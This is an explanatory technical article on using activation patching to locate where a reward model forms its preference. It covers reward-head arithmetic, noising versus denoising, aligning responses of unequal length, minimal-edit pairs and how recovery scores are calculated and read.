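# Swapping internal states between preferred and dispreferred responses to find where a reward model forms its preference

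## What a reward model computes and why its internal states are swapped

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Developers train it on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred, usually by human annotators or another language model. Training pushes the model to score the preferred response higher. The reward difference is the preferred response's score minus the dispreferred response's score. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a second language model, the policy, to write responses that score well.

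To find which parts of a reward model produce the difference in reward between two responses, researchers run the model on both, copy an internal state from one run into the other, and measure how much the score changes. This technique, called activation patching, comes from work on ordinary language models, and few people have tried it on reward models. Nadaf (2026), who presents a software library for this purpose in *reward-lens*, calls mechanistic evaluation of reward models "almost non-existent".

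Where a reward model forms its preference matters because the policy learns what the score rewards. Nadaf writes that an optimised policy takes over a reward model's wrong preferences "exactly, often amplified". "Exactly" is probably too strong, since a policy only learns from the responses it happens to produce in training, but its behaviour does depend on the reward model's preferences. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026), a reward model trained only for harmlessness scored a refusal above an informative answer, treating a request about an email as a privacy violation, while a model trained for helpfulness ranked the same two texts the other way round. Checking how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly will expose some faults of this sort, but it will not distinguish a model that rewards accuracy from one that rewards length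 if the accurate answers in the test set are also the long ones.

### From a language model to a score

Most reward models start as ordinary language models. A language model splits text into tokens, carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and multiplies the last vector by a large matrix, the unembedding, which yields one number for every token in the vocabulary. To get a reward model, developers remove that matrix and put a much smaller linear map in its place, the reward head:

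r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the final hidden state at the last token, and b is a constant. The vector w has the same length as h and is called the reward direction. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the open models Nadaf studied, h and w have 4,096 entries each, so the score is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers.

The head takes its input from the last token because each position in these networks draws only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's state can depend on the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as applying the training loss at the last token and discarding the outputs at all others. Applying the head at an earlier token would also produce a number, but no term in the loss directly constrains that number.

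Most recent models keep this design, though their sizes vary widely. *CRISP* (2026) adds a randomly initialised head to each of two small Qwen3 models and trains head and network together, while *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a linear predictor on a 72-billion-parameter model. *OR Else* (2026) is an exception. It freezes a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trains only a small nonlinear network on top, so the resulting reward model has no single reward direction. Preference training also leaves the states below this head unchanged, so swapping them would trace features the language model already had.

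The training loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it by giving each item i a hidden strength p(i) and setting the chance that i beats j to p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r turns this into

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

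and the loss on a pair is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred response and r⁻ that of the dispreferred one.

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.1 and the dispreferred one 0.6. The reward difference, 1.5, is the logarithm of the odds that the preferred response wins. The model therefore gives it a chance of σ(1.5), or about 82%, and the loss is 0.20. With equal scores, the chance would be 50% and the loss log 2, or about 0.693. If the scores were swapped, the chance would fall to 18% and the loss would rise to 1.70. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the chance or the loss, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and a score of 2.1 on its own carries no information about quality.

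The loss also determines which pairs change the network most. Its gradient includes the factor 1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. This factor is 0.5 at a tie and 0.18 in the example above, and it approaches zero as r⁺ − r⁻ grows. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore change the network little.

### The comparison happens outside the network

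The loss uses both responses, but the network processes each one independently. In Lambert's sample code, the training script calls the model on the preferred text, calls it again on the dispreferred text, and then subtracts one result from the other. After training, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) points out, the model can score any single response, given its prompt, without a second response for comparison.

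The response that scored 2.1 wins its first comparison, but it would lose a second one against a response that scored 3.4. The model's internal states when scoring it are the same in both cases, so no layer in that run can contain the result of the comparison.

A reward model scores each response in a separate run, so there is no literal point inside it where it decides between them. Researchers can instead look for where the difference between two texts becomes a difference in score, and the answer depends on the pair. Suppose a component adds 5 points for politeness. It contributes nothing to the reward difference when both responses are polite, even though it adds 5 points to each score, but it may account for nearly all of the difference when one response is rude. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two, can compare answers inside the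 network when both are in its input for a single run.

### The residual stream and its sublayers

Finding where a reward model forms its preference requires a way to divide the network into parts. The usual one comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, as a set of parts that communicate through a shared running total. This total is a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to the stream, which does no processing of its own.

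Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information from one token position to another; it consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and whose outputs add up. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, and its individual units are neurons. "Component" is a convenient word for any of these parts, whether a whole sublayer, a head or a neuron, whose output a researcher can replace. For layer ℓ the update is

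h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attn(ℓ) + mlp(ℓ)

Because the layers only ever add, the final state is the embedding plus the sum of all sublayer outputs. Multiplying that sum by the reward direction splits the score in the same way:

r = w · h(0) + Σ [w · attn(ℓ) + w · mlp(ℓ)] + b

A model with 32 layers has 64 sublayer terms. Subtracting the formula for the dispreferred response from the one for the preferred response removes b and leaves the difference in each sublayer's output between the two runs, measured along the reward direction.

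The split of a reward difference into 64 terms is best treated as a good approximation, because a normalisation step before the head rescales the final state by a factor that depends on the state itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that for a fixed input this step is roughly a linear map with one scaling factor, which is why most accounts leave it out of the notation. But a reward difference compares two responses, and their scaling factors may differ.

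The architecture also limits how the difference between the responses can reach the score. The two runs share a prompt, and no position uses information from later ones, so the states at the prompt tokens are identical. The runs diverge at the first token where the responses differ. If both responses end with the same end-of-text token, the last position also starts from the same token embedding. Any information that separates the two scores must then reach that position through attention, the only kind of sublayer that moves information between tokens, although MLPs may do much of the computation before and after attention moves it.

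Attribution calculates a component's contribution from the formula by projecting its output onto the reward direction. This takes little compute and no intervention, but it covers only the direct path from the component to the reward head. A component in layer 3 may also affect the score indirectly, through an attention head in layer 20 that uses its output. Its own term in the sum can then be close to zero even though the score depends on it heavily. To measure that dependence, a researcher has to change the component's output and rerun the rest of the network.

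### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two runs of the model. The researcher records internal states in a source run, starts a target run on a different input, replaces one state with the corresponding recorded state, and lets all later computation proceed normally. Barez and colleagues define the effect as the output measure on the untouched run minus its value on the altered run. For a language model, the measure is typically the difference between the logits (the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities) of two candidate words. For a reward model, it can be the score itself.

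Researchers can copy internal states in either direction between the two responses in a preference pair. Denoising copies a state from the run on the preferred response into the run on the dispreferred one, to test whether that state is enough to raise the score. Noising does the reverse, to test whether the original state was needed for the preferred response's score.

### History of the method

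The idea came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. In the textbook case, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin changes the outcome, so part of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", the language model GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, so changing one word raised the ratio of "he" to "she" more than ninetyfold. To find how much of this change passed through a given neuron, the researchers kept the sentence about the nurse and swapped in the value the neuron took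 for the man. They also noted that a network can run on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of this method, which they named causal tracing, to look for where a model stores facts. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one hidden state at a time. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests pointed to the MLP sublayers in the middle of the network.

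In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used matched sentences instead of noise, which is a crude way to damage an input. Their prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", and the replacement states came from the same sentence with three unrelated names. They also limited some swaps to particular routes between components, a method called path patching. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that performs most of the task. Some of those heads are backups, which copy the name to the output only after researchers disable the heads that normally do so. An intervention can therefore activate a mechanism that was idle in the ordinary run, and removing a component may barely change the output even if the model normally relies on it.

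### Why preference pairs suit the method

In all of this earlier work, researchers had to build the contrast themselves by choosing a word to change, a level of noise, or a template to fill with names. Preference data already contain a contrast, because each pair supplies two inputs with the same prompt, and a model that has learned the preference gives them different scores. Nadaf also finds reward models convenient because they output one number, rather than scores for tens of thousands of candidate tokens, and because the reward head fixes the direction along which to measure, so researchers do not have to choose which two words to compare.

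The earlier experiments compared sentences that were identical except for one word, such as "nurse" in place of "man". Two responses to a prompt, however, can differ in length, tone, layout and factual content at once, and their tokens no longer line up after the first few words. If a swap changes the score, the copied state carries something the score depends on, but the swap doesn't show which of the many differences between the responses is responsible.

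## How states are exchanged between two responses

To test one preference pair, a researcher runs the reward model twice normally, then once more for each state being tested. The steps below are adapted for reward models from the language model procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024).

1. Run the model on the prompt with the preferred response, then on the prompt with the dispreferred one. Note both scores, and store the internal states of the source run.
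2. Choose a component, a layer and a set of token positions.
3. Start the target run again on its own text. At the chosen place, overwrite the state with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and note the new score.
5. Return to step 2 with the next component, layer or position, starting from an unaltered target run each time.

The loop yields one new score per swap, which researchers usually convert into a share of the reward difference, the recovery.

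All this repetition is slow. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Nadaf's library takes about 30 minutes on one data-centre GPU to swap the 64 sublayer outputs for a single pair, whereas attribution takes about ten seconds. That model has 32 attention heads per layer, so testing every head takes 1,024 runs, and testing every sublayer separately at 200 response positions takes 12,800. Researchers can shorten the search with a gradient-based estimate of each swap's effect:

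Δr ≈ (h_source − h_target) · ∇r

Here ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the state in the target run, and one backward pass gives it for every component at once. The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, so the leading candidates still need to be checked with a real swap. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extends an estimate of this kind to connections between individual token positions.

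The code can also be tested easily by copying a run's own states back into it, which should leave the output exactly as it was. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) did this in *Deneb-Vritra* with a network that chooses among answer options, and measured a difference of 0.0.

### Noising, denoising and zero ablation

Denoising tests whether a state is enough to raise the score, and noising tests whether the state is needed for the higher score. A state can meet either condition without meeting the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why.

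A reward model might add 4 points only when a response both gives a figure and names its source, with one component detecting the figure and another detecting the source. The preferred response has both, and the dispreferred one has neither. Denoising the figure component alone does nothing because the source is still missing, but noising it removes all 4 points. If either feature were enough to earn the 4 points, denoising either component would add 4 points, while noising either one alone would do nothing because the other would still supply them. Nadaf's library uses noising by default, so a search that keeps the default setting can miss components that have the same effect.

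Denoising can also mislead in later layers, because a late component's stored output already reflects what earlier components did in the source run. Copying that output may restore the whole score even if earlier components produced most of the difference. A large effect therefore shows that the difference passes through the component, but not necessarily that it arises there.

Researchers who study language models often call the two inputs "clean" and "corrupted". These names fit preference pairs badly, since neither response is a damaged copy of the other. Which direction counts as denoising depends only on which response is labelled clean. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, swapped states between questions about short-term and long-term goals. They point out that denoising after exchanging the two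 inputs' roles is the same intervention as noising with the original roles.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros and needs no second response. It tests whether the score depends on the component at all, even if the component represents a feature that both responses share. If both responses are polite, for example, swapping the output of the politeness component from the previous section changes little, but zeroing it lowers either response's score by 5 points. Zero ablation is therefore better for finding what a score depends on, while a swap is better for finding what makes two scores differ. Zeros are an unusual input for the later layers, so zero ablation has a high risk of creating an off-distribution state. A milder version, mean ablation, inserts the component's average output over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this "slightly more principled" because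 zero has no special meaning for most internal states.

### What to replace

The size of the replaced unit determines what a swap can reveal.

| Unit | What the swap replaces | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one position | Everything the network has accumulated there up to that layer | By which layer the difference has reached that position |
| Sublayer output | What one attention or MLP sublayer adds | Which layers, and which kind of sublayer, matter |
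| Attention head | One head's part of the attention output | Which head moves the relevant information |
| Neuron | One number inside an MLP sublayer | Whether a single unit matters |
| Direction | The part of a state that lies along one vector | Whether a particular feature carries the difference |
| Path | One component's output, but only as input to one other component | Whether an effect is direct or runs through an intermediary |

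Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller units once the relevant layers are clear. Swapping the residual stream tests many components at once but doesn't separate their effects. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) used such swaps to show that by layer 16, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct had determined whether to answer from the context or from prior knowledge. The swaps could not show which attention sublayers had brought in that information, but later experiments on those sublayers identified layers 13 to 16.

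Testing very small units has the opposite problem, because it can miss a mechanism made of many parts that each have little effect. Khan and colleagues examined a network that tends to choose an answer option by its name even when the option's description contradicts the name. When they blocked attention to the names in layers 14 to 17, the share of such errors fell from 66.9% to 16.2%. But removing any single attention head changed the error share by at most 8.8 percentage points, and the ten most influential heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. Someone searching head by head could easily have concluded that no particular part of the network was responsible.

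Swapping in a single head's output may also have little effect unless other states are restored with it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model compares numbers, found that one head's output had almost no effect in an otherwise unaltered target run. The study therefore also restored the residual stream one layer earlier, and used that restoration alone as the baseline. In a reward model, the same step would separate the head's effect from that of the restored stream.

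To swap a direction, the researcher takes a vector u of length 1 and changes only the part of the target state that lies along it:

h_new = h_target + [u · (h_source − h_target)] u

Swapping only the component along a direction u leaves everything orthogonal to u unchanged. The researcher has to choose u, and some choices give a trivial result. If u points along the reward direction and the swap takes place at the last token, just before the reward head, the target's score becomes exactly the source's score. This follows from how the head works, so it gives no evidence about where the difference came from.

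Path patching helps when two components both matter but their relation is unclear. Component A may affect the score only through component B. Or A may affect the score directly, while B takes A's output and strengthens or weakens that effect. Ordinary swaps can give the same results in both cases. Path patching swaps A's output only where it enters the reward head and leaves B's input unchanged, which changes the score in the second case but not in the first.

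### Swaps with a guaranteed result

The architecture alone fixes the outcome of two kinds of swap, so a researcher can work it out without running the model.

The first kind is a swap at any position before the responses diverge. Let d be the first position at which the two token sequences differ. Before the first layer, the state at position i is the embedding of token i, so it is the same in both runs for every i < d. Now assume that all states before d agree after layer ℓ − 1. At position i, the attention sublayer uses only the states at positions 1 to i, and the MLP sublayer uses only the state at position i. For i < d, both sublayers therefore receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs in both runs, so the states also agree after layer ℓ. By induction, they agree at every layer.

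Swapping a state at a prompt position replaces a vector with an identical copy, which is why *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) calls such swaps "pointless". The same applies to any opening words that the two responses share. The prompt can still strongly affect the score, but it can contribute to a difference between the responses only through later positions, which attend to it.

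This proof requires causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. It fails for DeBERTa, an encoder with bidirectional attention, because a change in the response can alter the states at the prompt tokens. One of the five reward models that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested in *One Bias After Another* is built on DeBERTa.

The second kind is a swap of the whole residual stream at every position, between inputs of equal length. Write H(ℓ) for the table of all residual-stream states after layer ℓ, with one row per position. The layers after ℓ and the reward head use nothing about the text except this table, so the score is a fixed function of it:

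r = F_ℓ(H(ℓ))

Replacing the target's table with the source's gives F_ℓ(H_source(ℓ)), which is the source's score. This holds at every layer ℓ, including the embeddings, where the swap is the same as replacing one text with the other. A plot of recovery against layer would therefore be flat at 100%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call swaps at all positions "uninformative" for this reason, and swap the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

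A swap can therefore locate where the preference forms only if it is limited to some components or some positions. Replacing one sublayer's output at every position is informative because the target's residual stream still contains the earlier layers' outputs for its own text. So is replacing the residual stream at one position, because later layers can still use the target's states at the other positions.

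For the last token, both ends of the curve are fixed. If the two responses end with the same token, swapping its embedding changes nothing, and after the final layer the swap transfers the whole score. The experiment can only reveal where between these ends the effect appears. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows that it can appear late. In cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word, the researchers replaced the state at one position with the state from a run without the instruction. Up to layer 17, this changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01, because later layers could still draw on the instruction at other positions. At layer 27, it raised the probability by 0.38. Full recovery in the last few layers of a reward model is likewise to be expected. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes a residual-stream swap after a certain layer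 as equivalent to "hard-coding" the other run's output.

### When the responses differ in length

Two responses to the same prompt rarely have the same number of tokens, so the researcher needs a rule for matching source positions to target positions. Nadaf's library copies each source state into the target position with the same number and drops any source states beyond the target's length.

The table applies this rule to two short answers to the question "Is tea acidic?". For simplicity, each word or punctuation mark counts as one token, and the numbering starts after the prompt.

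| Position | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | Well |
| 2 | is | , |
| 3 | mildly | tea |
| 4 | acidic | is |
| 5 | . | probably |
| 6 | end-of-text token | acidic |
| 7 | (none) | . |
| 8 | (none) | end-of-text token |

In denoising, the preferred response is the source, and the library copies its six states into positions 1 to 6 of the dispreferred response's run. The state for "mildly" replaces the one for "tea", and the state for the end-of-text token replaces the one for "acidic". Positions 7 and 8 keep their own states. Since the reward head takes its input from position 8, a copied state can affect the score only if a later attention sublayer carries information from it to that position. No attention sublayer follows the last layer, so swapping an output in that layer has exactly zero effect, however much the layer contributes to the reward difference.

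In noising, the library cuts the eight source states to six. Position 6 of the target, which supplies the score, therefore receives the state for "acidic", which comes before the end of the dispreferred response. The truncation discards the state that produced the dispreferred response's score.

The same thing happens with real responses of different lengths. The target's last token keeps its own state if the target is longer than the source, and receives a state from partway through the source if the target is shorter. The measured effects will therefore depend on which response is longer, especially in late layers.

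Nadaf calls the rule "the right thing" for pairs that share a prompt. It lines up the prompts correctly, but swapping states there has no effect. Once the responses diverge, there is little reason to think that two tokens at the same position play the same role.

### Other ways to line up two responses

The simplest alternative is to swap only the states at the last token of each response, even if those tokens are at different positions. This works for responses of any length and always includes the state that the reward head uses. It can show at which layer the difference reaches the last token, but not which earlier words it came from or how it changed along the way. For sublayer outputs, it measures only what a sublayer writes at the last position, so an MLP whose contribution comes at a sentence in the middle of the response will seem irrelevant.

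Researchers can keep the earlier positions by matching stretches of text that do the same job. Haklay and colleagues label spans by role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject despite their different lengths. A researcher could similarly divide two responses into an opening, a main claim, an example and a closing line. The labels say which spans belong together, but the researcher still has to pair the tokens inside them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do this by linear interpolation between fixed landmarks. If a span runs from a to b in the source and from a′ to b′ in the target, source position p goes to

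p′ = a′ + (p − a) / (b − a) × (b′ − a′)

If a span covers positions 10 to 20 in one text and 10 to 30 in the other, position 15 maps to position 20. The 11 source states fill only 11 of the 21 target positions, so the other ten keep their own states unless the researcher adds a rule for them. The landmarks in this study came from a rigid template with headings such as "TASK" and "CONSTRAINT". Free-form responses may have no comparable landmarks except paragraph breaks, and one response may contain an example or a warning with no counterpart in the other.

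Spans also let us combine results across many pairs, since the fortieth token of one response does not correspond to the fortieth token of another. But adding up effects over positions can hide them. A head might raise the score at one sentence and lower it at the next, for a total near zero. To measure this effect in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues ranked the model's internal connections twice, once letting opposite effects cancel and once preventing it. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, while rankings from different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%. Swapping a component at all positions at once has a similar weakness, because it returns only the net effect.

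Another option is to use only pairs of equal length. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing key words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its swaps to replaced words and spelling errors, and excludes pairs whose token counts differ. Padding can make some of the excluded pairs usable, but it may alter the output. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) pads each segment separately and discards samples in which the model's preference between two answers becomes too extreme after padding. The equivalent precaution for a reward model would be to score each response before and after padding.

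Two responses of equal length align only if their words match as well. Two independently written responses of 80 tokens each are no better aligned than the tea answers. Keeping only pairs of equal length would also remove most natural pairs and make it impossible to study how the model treats length.

Averaging over tokens removes the need to match tokens between the two responses. *YFPO* (2026), a training method, averages the activity of selected neurons over all tokens of each response and compares the averages for the preferred and dispreferred responses. It does not swap states, but a researcher could do so by writing the preferred response's average into every response position of the other run. The average loses word order and may not resemble the state at any real token. Averaging suits a feature spread through the whole text, such as tone, better than a factual error in a single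 word.

None of these methods works for every pair. For natural responses of different lengths, last-token swaps are probably the safest first step because they don't require guessing which words correspond. Finding where in the text a difference begins requires better-aligned pairs, which someone usually has to write.

### Choosing the pair

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to illustrate how the choice of second input affects which parts of the model are found. Swapping in states from an Italian version of the prompt finds the parts that represent the language, while swapping in states from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark. The results differ because each second input differs from the original prompt in a different way.

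Natural preference pairs differ in too many ways for a swap to isolate the effect of any one. A minimal edit changes only one attribute of a response. Fein and colleagues made such a pair by putting the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in one response and stating it directly in the other. A swap can locate a preference only if the two responses receive different rewards, and this edit does affect scores. Hedging the correct answer lowered the accuracy of their reward models by 22.6% on average.

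The hedged and direct answers differ in length but end in the same words, so a researcher can match those words even though their positions differ. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) does this with a prompt and a copy that has extra text in front. Some attributes, such as length, rule out a close match. To study length, Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct answers to maths questions from 171 words to 477 on average.

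Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, offer a more general way to produce edits. They use 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model first picks out the relevant words in both responses. It then rewrites one response around those words, making the higher-scored response worse on that attribute or the lower-scored one better. This keeps the edited response close to the original. The reward model then scores every edit. An edit that reverses its preference is a counterfactual, and one that does not is a semifactual.

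In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model prefers "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend" to a vague suggestion to read a book. Changing "practise with" to "copy from" makes the advice more harmful, and its score falls below that of the vague suggestion. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" instead makes the advice less helpful, which lowers its score but does not reverse the preference.

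Jiang and colleagues examine only the model's scores, not its internal states, but their edits would suit activation patching well. A researcher would pair the original response with its edited version and try to explain the difference between their scores. Semifactuals would then be as useful as counterfactuals, because patching requires only a difference in score, not a reversed preference. Both edits to the chemistry answer replace two words with two words, so the sentences should line up almost token for token. If swaps at one component restored the score after the "copy from" edit but not after the "some things" edit, the component would seem to respond to harmfulness rather than to any loss of quality.

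Such a pair also leaves fewer positions to test, because the states before the edit are identical. The researcher can test the edited words separately from the unchanged words after them, whose states differ only because attention carries information from the edit. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* makes this division in language models. In a reward model, it would help distinguish the positions where a difference enters from the later positions that carry it.

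Asking a language model to change one attribute does not guarantee that it will change only that attribute, or that the reward model will respond to the change. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested candidate explanations by adding a behaviour to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. With the method of Jiang and colleagues, both scores moved as expected for only 19% to 23% of candidates, depending on the reward model, compared with 38% to 48% for explainer models that He and colleagues trained for the task. Many edits will therefore be useless for swapping, so a researcher should score them all before spending half an hour of computing time on each.

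An edit may move the score for the wrong reason. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, hand-edited responses still differed in punctuation, which affected the reward on its own. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that rewrites by a language model can seriously bias estimates of how much an attribute matters, because they change other things too. They correct for this by having the language model change the attribute and then change it back, and comparing the two rewritten texts. Both texts then carry the language model's incidental changes, so most of these should cancel out. The same two texts could serve as the source and target of a swap.

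Minimal edits can also be too narrow, because a component that matters for one hedging phrase may not matter when a reward model compares two independently written essays. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small variations for exploring a network and a wide range of inputs for confirming the findings. For reward models, that would mean using edited pairs to form a hypothesis about a component, then testing it on natural pairs, swapping the last token's state where the words do not line up.

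## How recovery of the score is calculated and read

The score after a swap means little without the two original scores. A rise of 0.5 closes most of the gap for a pair whose scores differ by 0.6, but only 5% of it for a pair whose scores differ by 10. Researchers therefore divide the change in score by the difference between the two original scores.

### Recovery and loss

Write r⁺ for the score of the preferred response, r⁻ for that of the dispreferred one, and r* for the score after the swap. Denoising starts from the dispreferred response, so recovery is the share of the distance from r⁻ to r⁺ that the swap covers:

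recovery = (r* − r⁻) / (r⁺ − r⁻)

Noising starts from the preferred response. The matching quantity is the loss, the share of the same distance that the swap takes away:

loss = (r⁺ − r*) / (r⁺ − r⁻)

Suppose the preferred response scores 4 and the dispreferred response scores −2, a reward difference of 6. If a denoising patch raises the dispreferred response's score to 2.5, the recovery is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. If a noising patch lowers the preferred response's score to 3.1, the loss is 0.9 / 6 = 0.15.

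The recovery formula comes from work on language models, where Zhang and Nanda apply it to logit differences. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) apply it to a network that scores how likely two passages are to share an author. This is close to the reward model case because the network gives one score to each of two competing texts. Nadaf's library also divides its noising effects by the reward difference, so a value of 1.0 means the swap "fully kills the preference". At that value, the preferred response's score has fallen to the dispreferred response's original score, so the two are tied. Above 1, the ranking reverses.

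Adding a constant to every score changes neither share. With 10 added throughout, the denoising example becomes (12.5 − 8) / (14 − 8), which is still 0.75. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves both shares unchanged. This matters for comparing models because their scores are on very different scales. In Nadaf's data, the average reward difference ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 points in the Skywork model, depending on the type of pair, and from 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 objectives.

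A recovery of 0% does not mean the same thing in every study. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit in GPT-2 small by dividing the logit difference after the intervention by the one before it, without subtracting a baseline, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. On that scale 0% means the model gives the two names equal logits, whereas on Zhang and Nanda's scale it means the model behaves as it did on the second input. If the second input turns a logit difference of 3 into −3, an intervention that makes the logits equal counts as 0% on the first scale and 50% on the second. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect, such as the direction of the swap or the token positions it covered. The difference between a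 recovery of 80% in one study and 60% in another may therefore come only from the methods used.

### When recovery and loss disagree

Suppose two components each output 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the dispreferred one. Three reward models could all turn these outputs into a score of 4 for the preferred response and −2 for the dispreferred one. In the first, an output of 1 from either component is enough to produce the score of 4. In the second, both components must output 1. In the third, each component adds part of the difference between the two scores.

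| Reward model | Score after denoising a | Recovery | Score after noising a | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 6·max(a, b) − 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| r = 6·min(a, b) − 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| r = 3a + 3b − 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows give numbers for the logic gates from the previous section. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains that, for circuits in general, noising starts with every component "on" and turns one off, while denoising starts with every component off and turns one on.

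A recovery of zero shows only that the state is not enough by itself to raise the score. In the second model, which takes the minimum, denoising a changes nothing, yet the score cannot rise without a. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, makes a common mistake when it explains that if the output is unchanged after a swap into the target run, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere".

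Real components will mostly fall between these extremes. If the recovery of 0.75 and the loss of 0.15 in the worked example came from the same component, that component could restore most of the score alone, but the rest of the network could also produce most of it without that component. This would suggest that the components overlap, a case closer to the maximum than to the minimum.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the difference between noising and denoising to classify the connections between components. They searched GPT-2 small once with each method, then labelled connections AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising found them, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how far the output moved, repeating this 30 times per component.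 Removing one AND connection moved the output about as far as removing two. Removing one OR connection moved it very little. Removing two ADDER connections moved it much further than removing one, as expected if each contributes separately.

The OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, while AND connections tended to join components with different functions. ADDER connections contributed the most to the output. These results come from one small language model, and nobody has shown that reward models have the same mix. The labels also depend on where the search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the same number of connections from each.

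Someone studying a reward model can apply the same idea without a full search by swapping the states of only the leading components, in both directions. This takes twice as much compute as testing one direction, but a component that matters in only one direction is easy to misread without the result from the other.

### Why the shares need not add up to 1

The recoveries of all components need not sum to 1, so a recovery of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of the preference is in that component. In the table above, where a and b play identical roles, their recoveries sum to 2 for the maximum, 0 for the minimum and 1 for the additive model. Their losses sum to 0, 2 and 1 respectively.

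These totals are connected. Let f(a, b) be the share of the reward difference present when the two components have the values a and b, so that f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. Then

recovery of a = f(1, 0)

loss of b = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − recovery of a

Turning a on in the dispreferred run produces the same combination as turning b off in the preferred run. The two recoveries and two losses therefore always sum to 2, so if the recoveries sum to more than 1, the losses sum to less than 1 by the same amount.

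This identity assumes that components act independently, but components in different layers often do not. Suppose component B only passes on what it receives from component A, and the score depends only on B. Denoising either one restores everything, and noising either one removes everything. The two recoveries and two losses therefore each equal 1 and sum to 4. Recovery and loss agree here, as they do in the additive model, but both components carry the same effect, so adding their contributions would count it twice.

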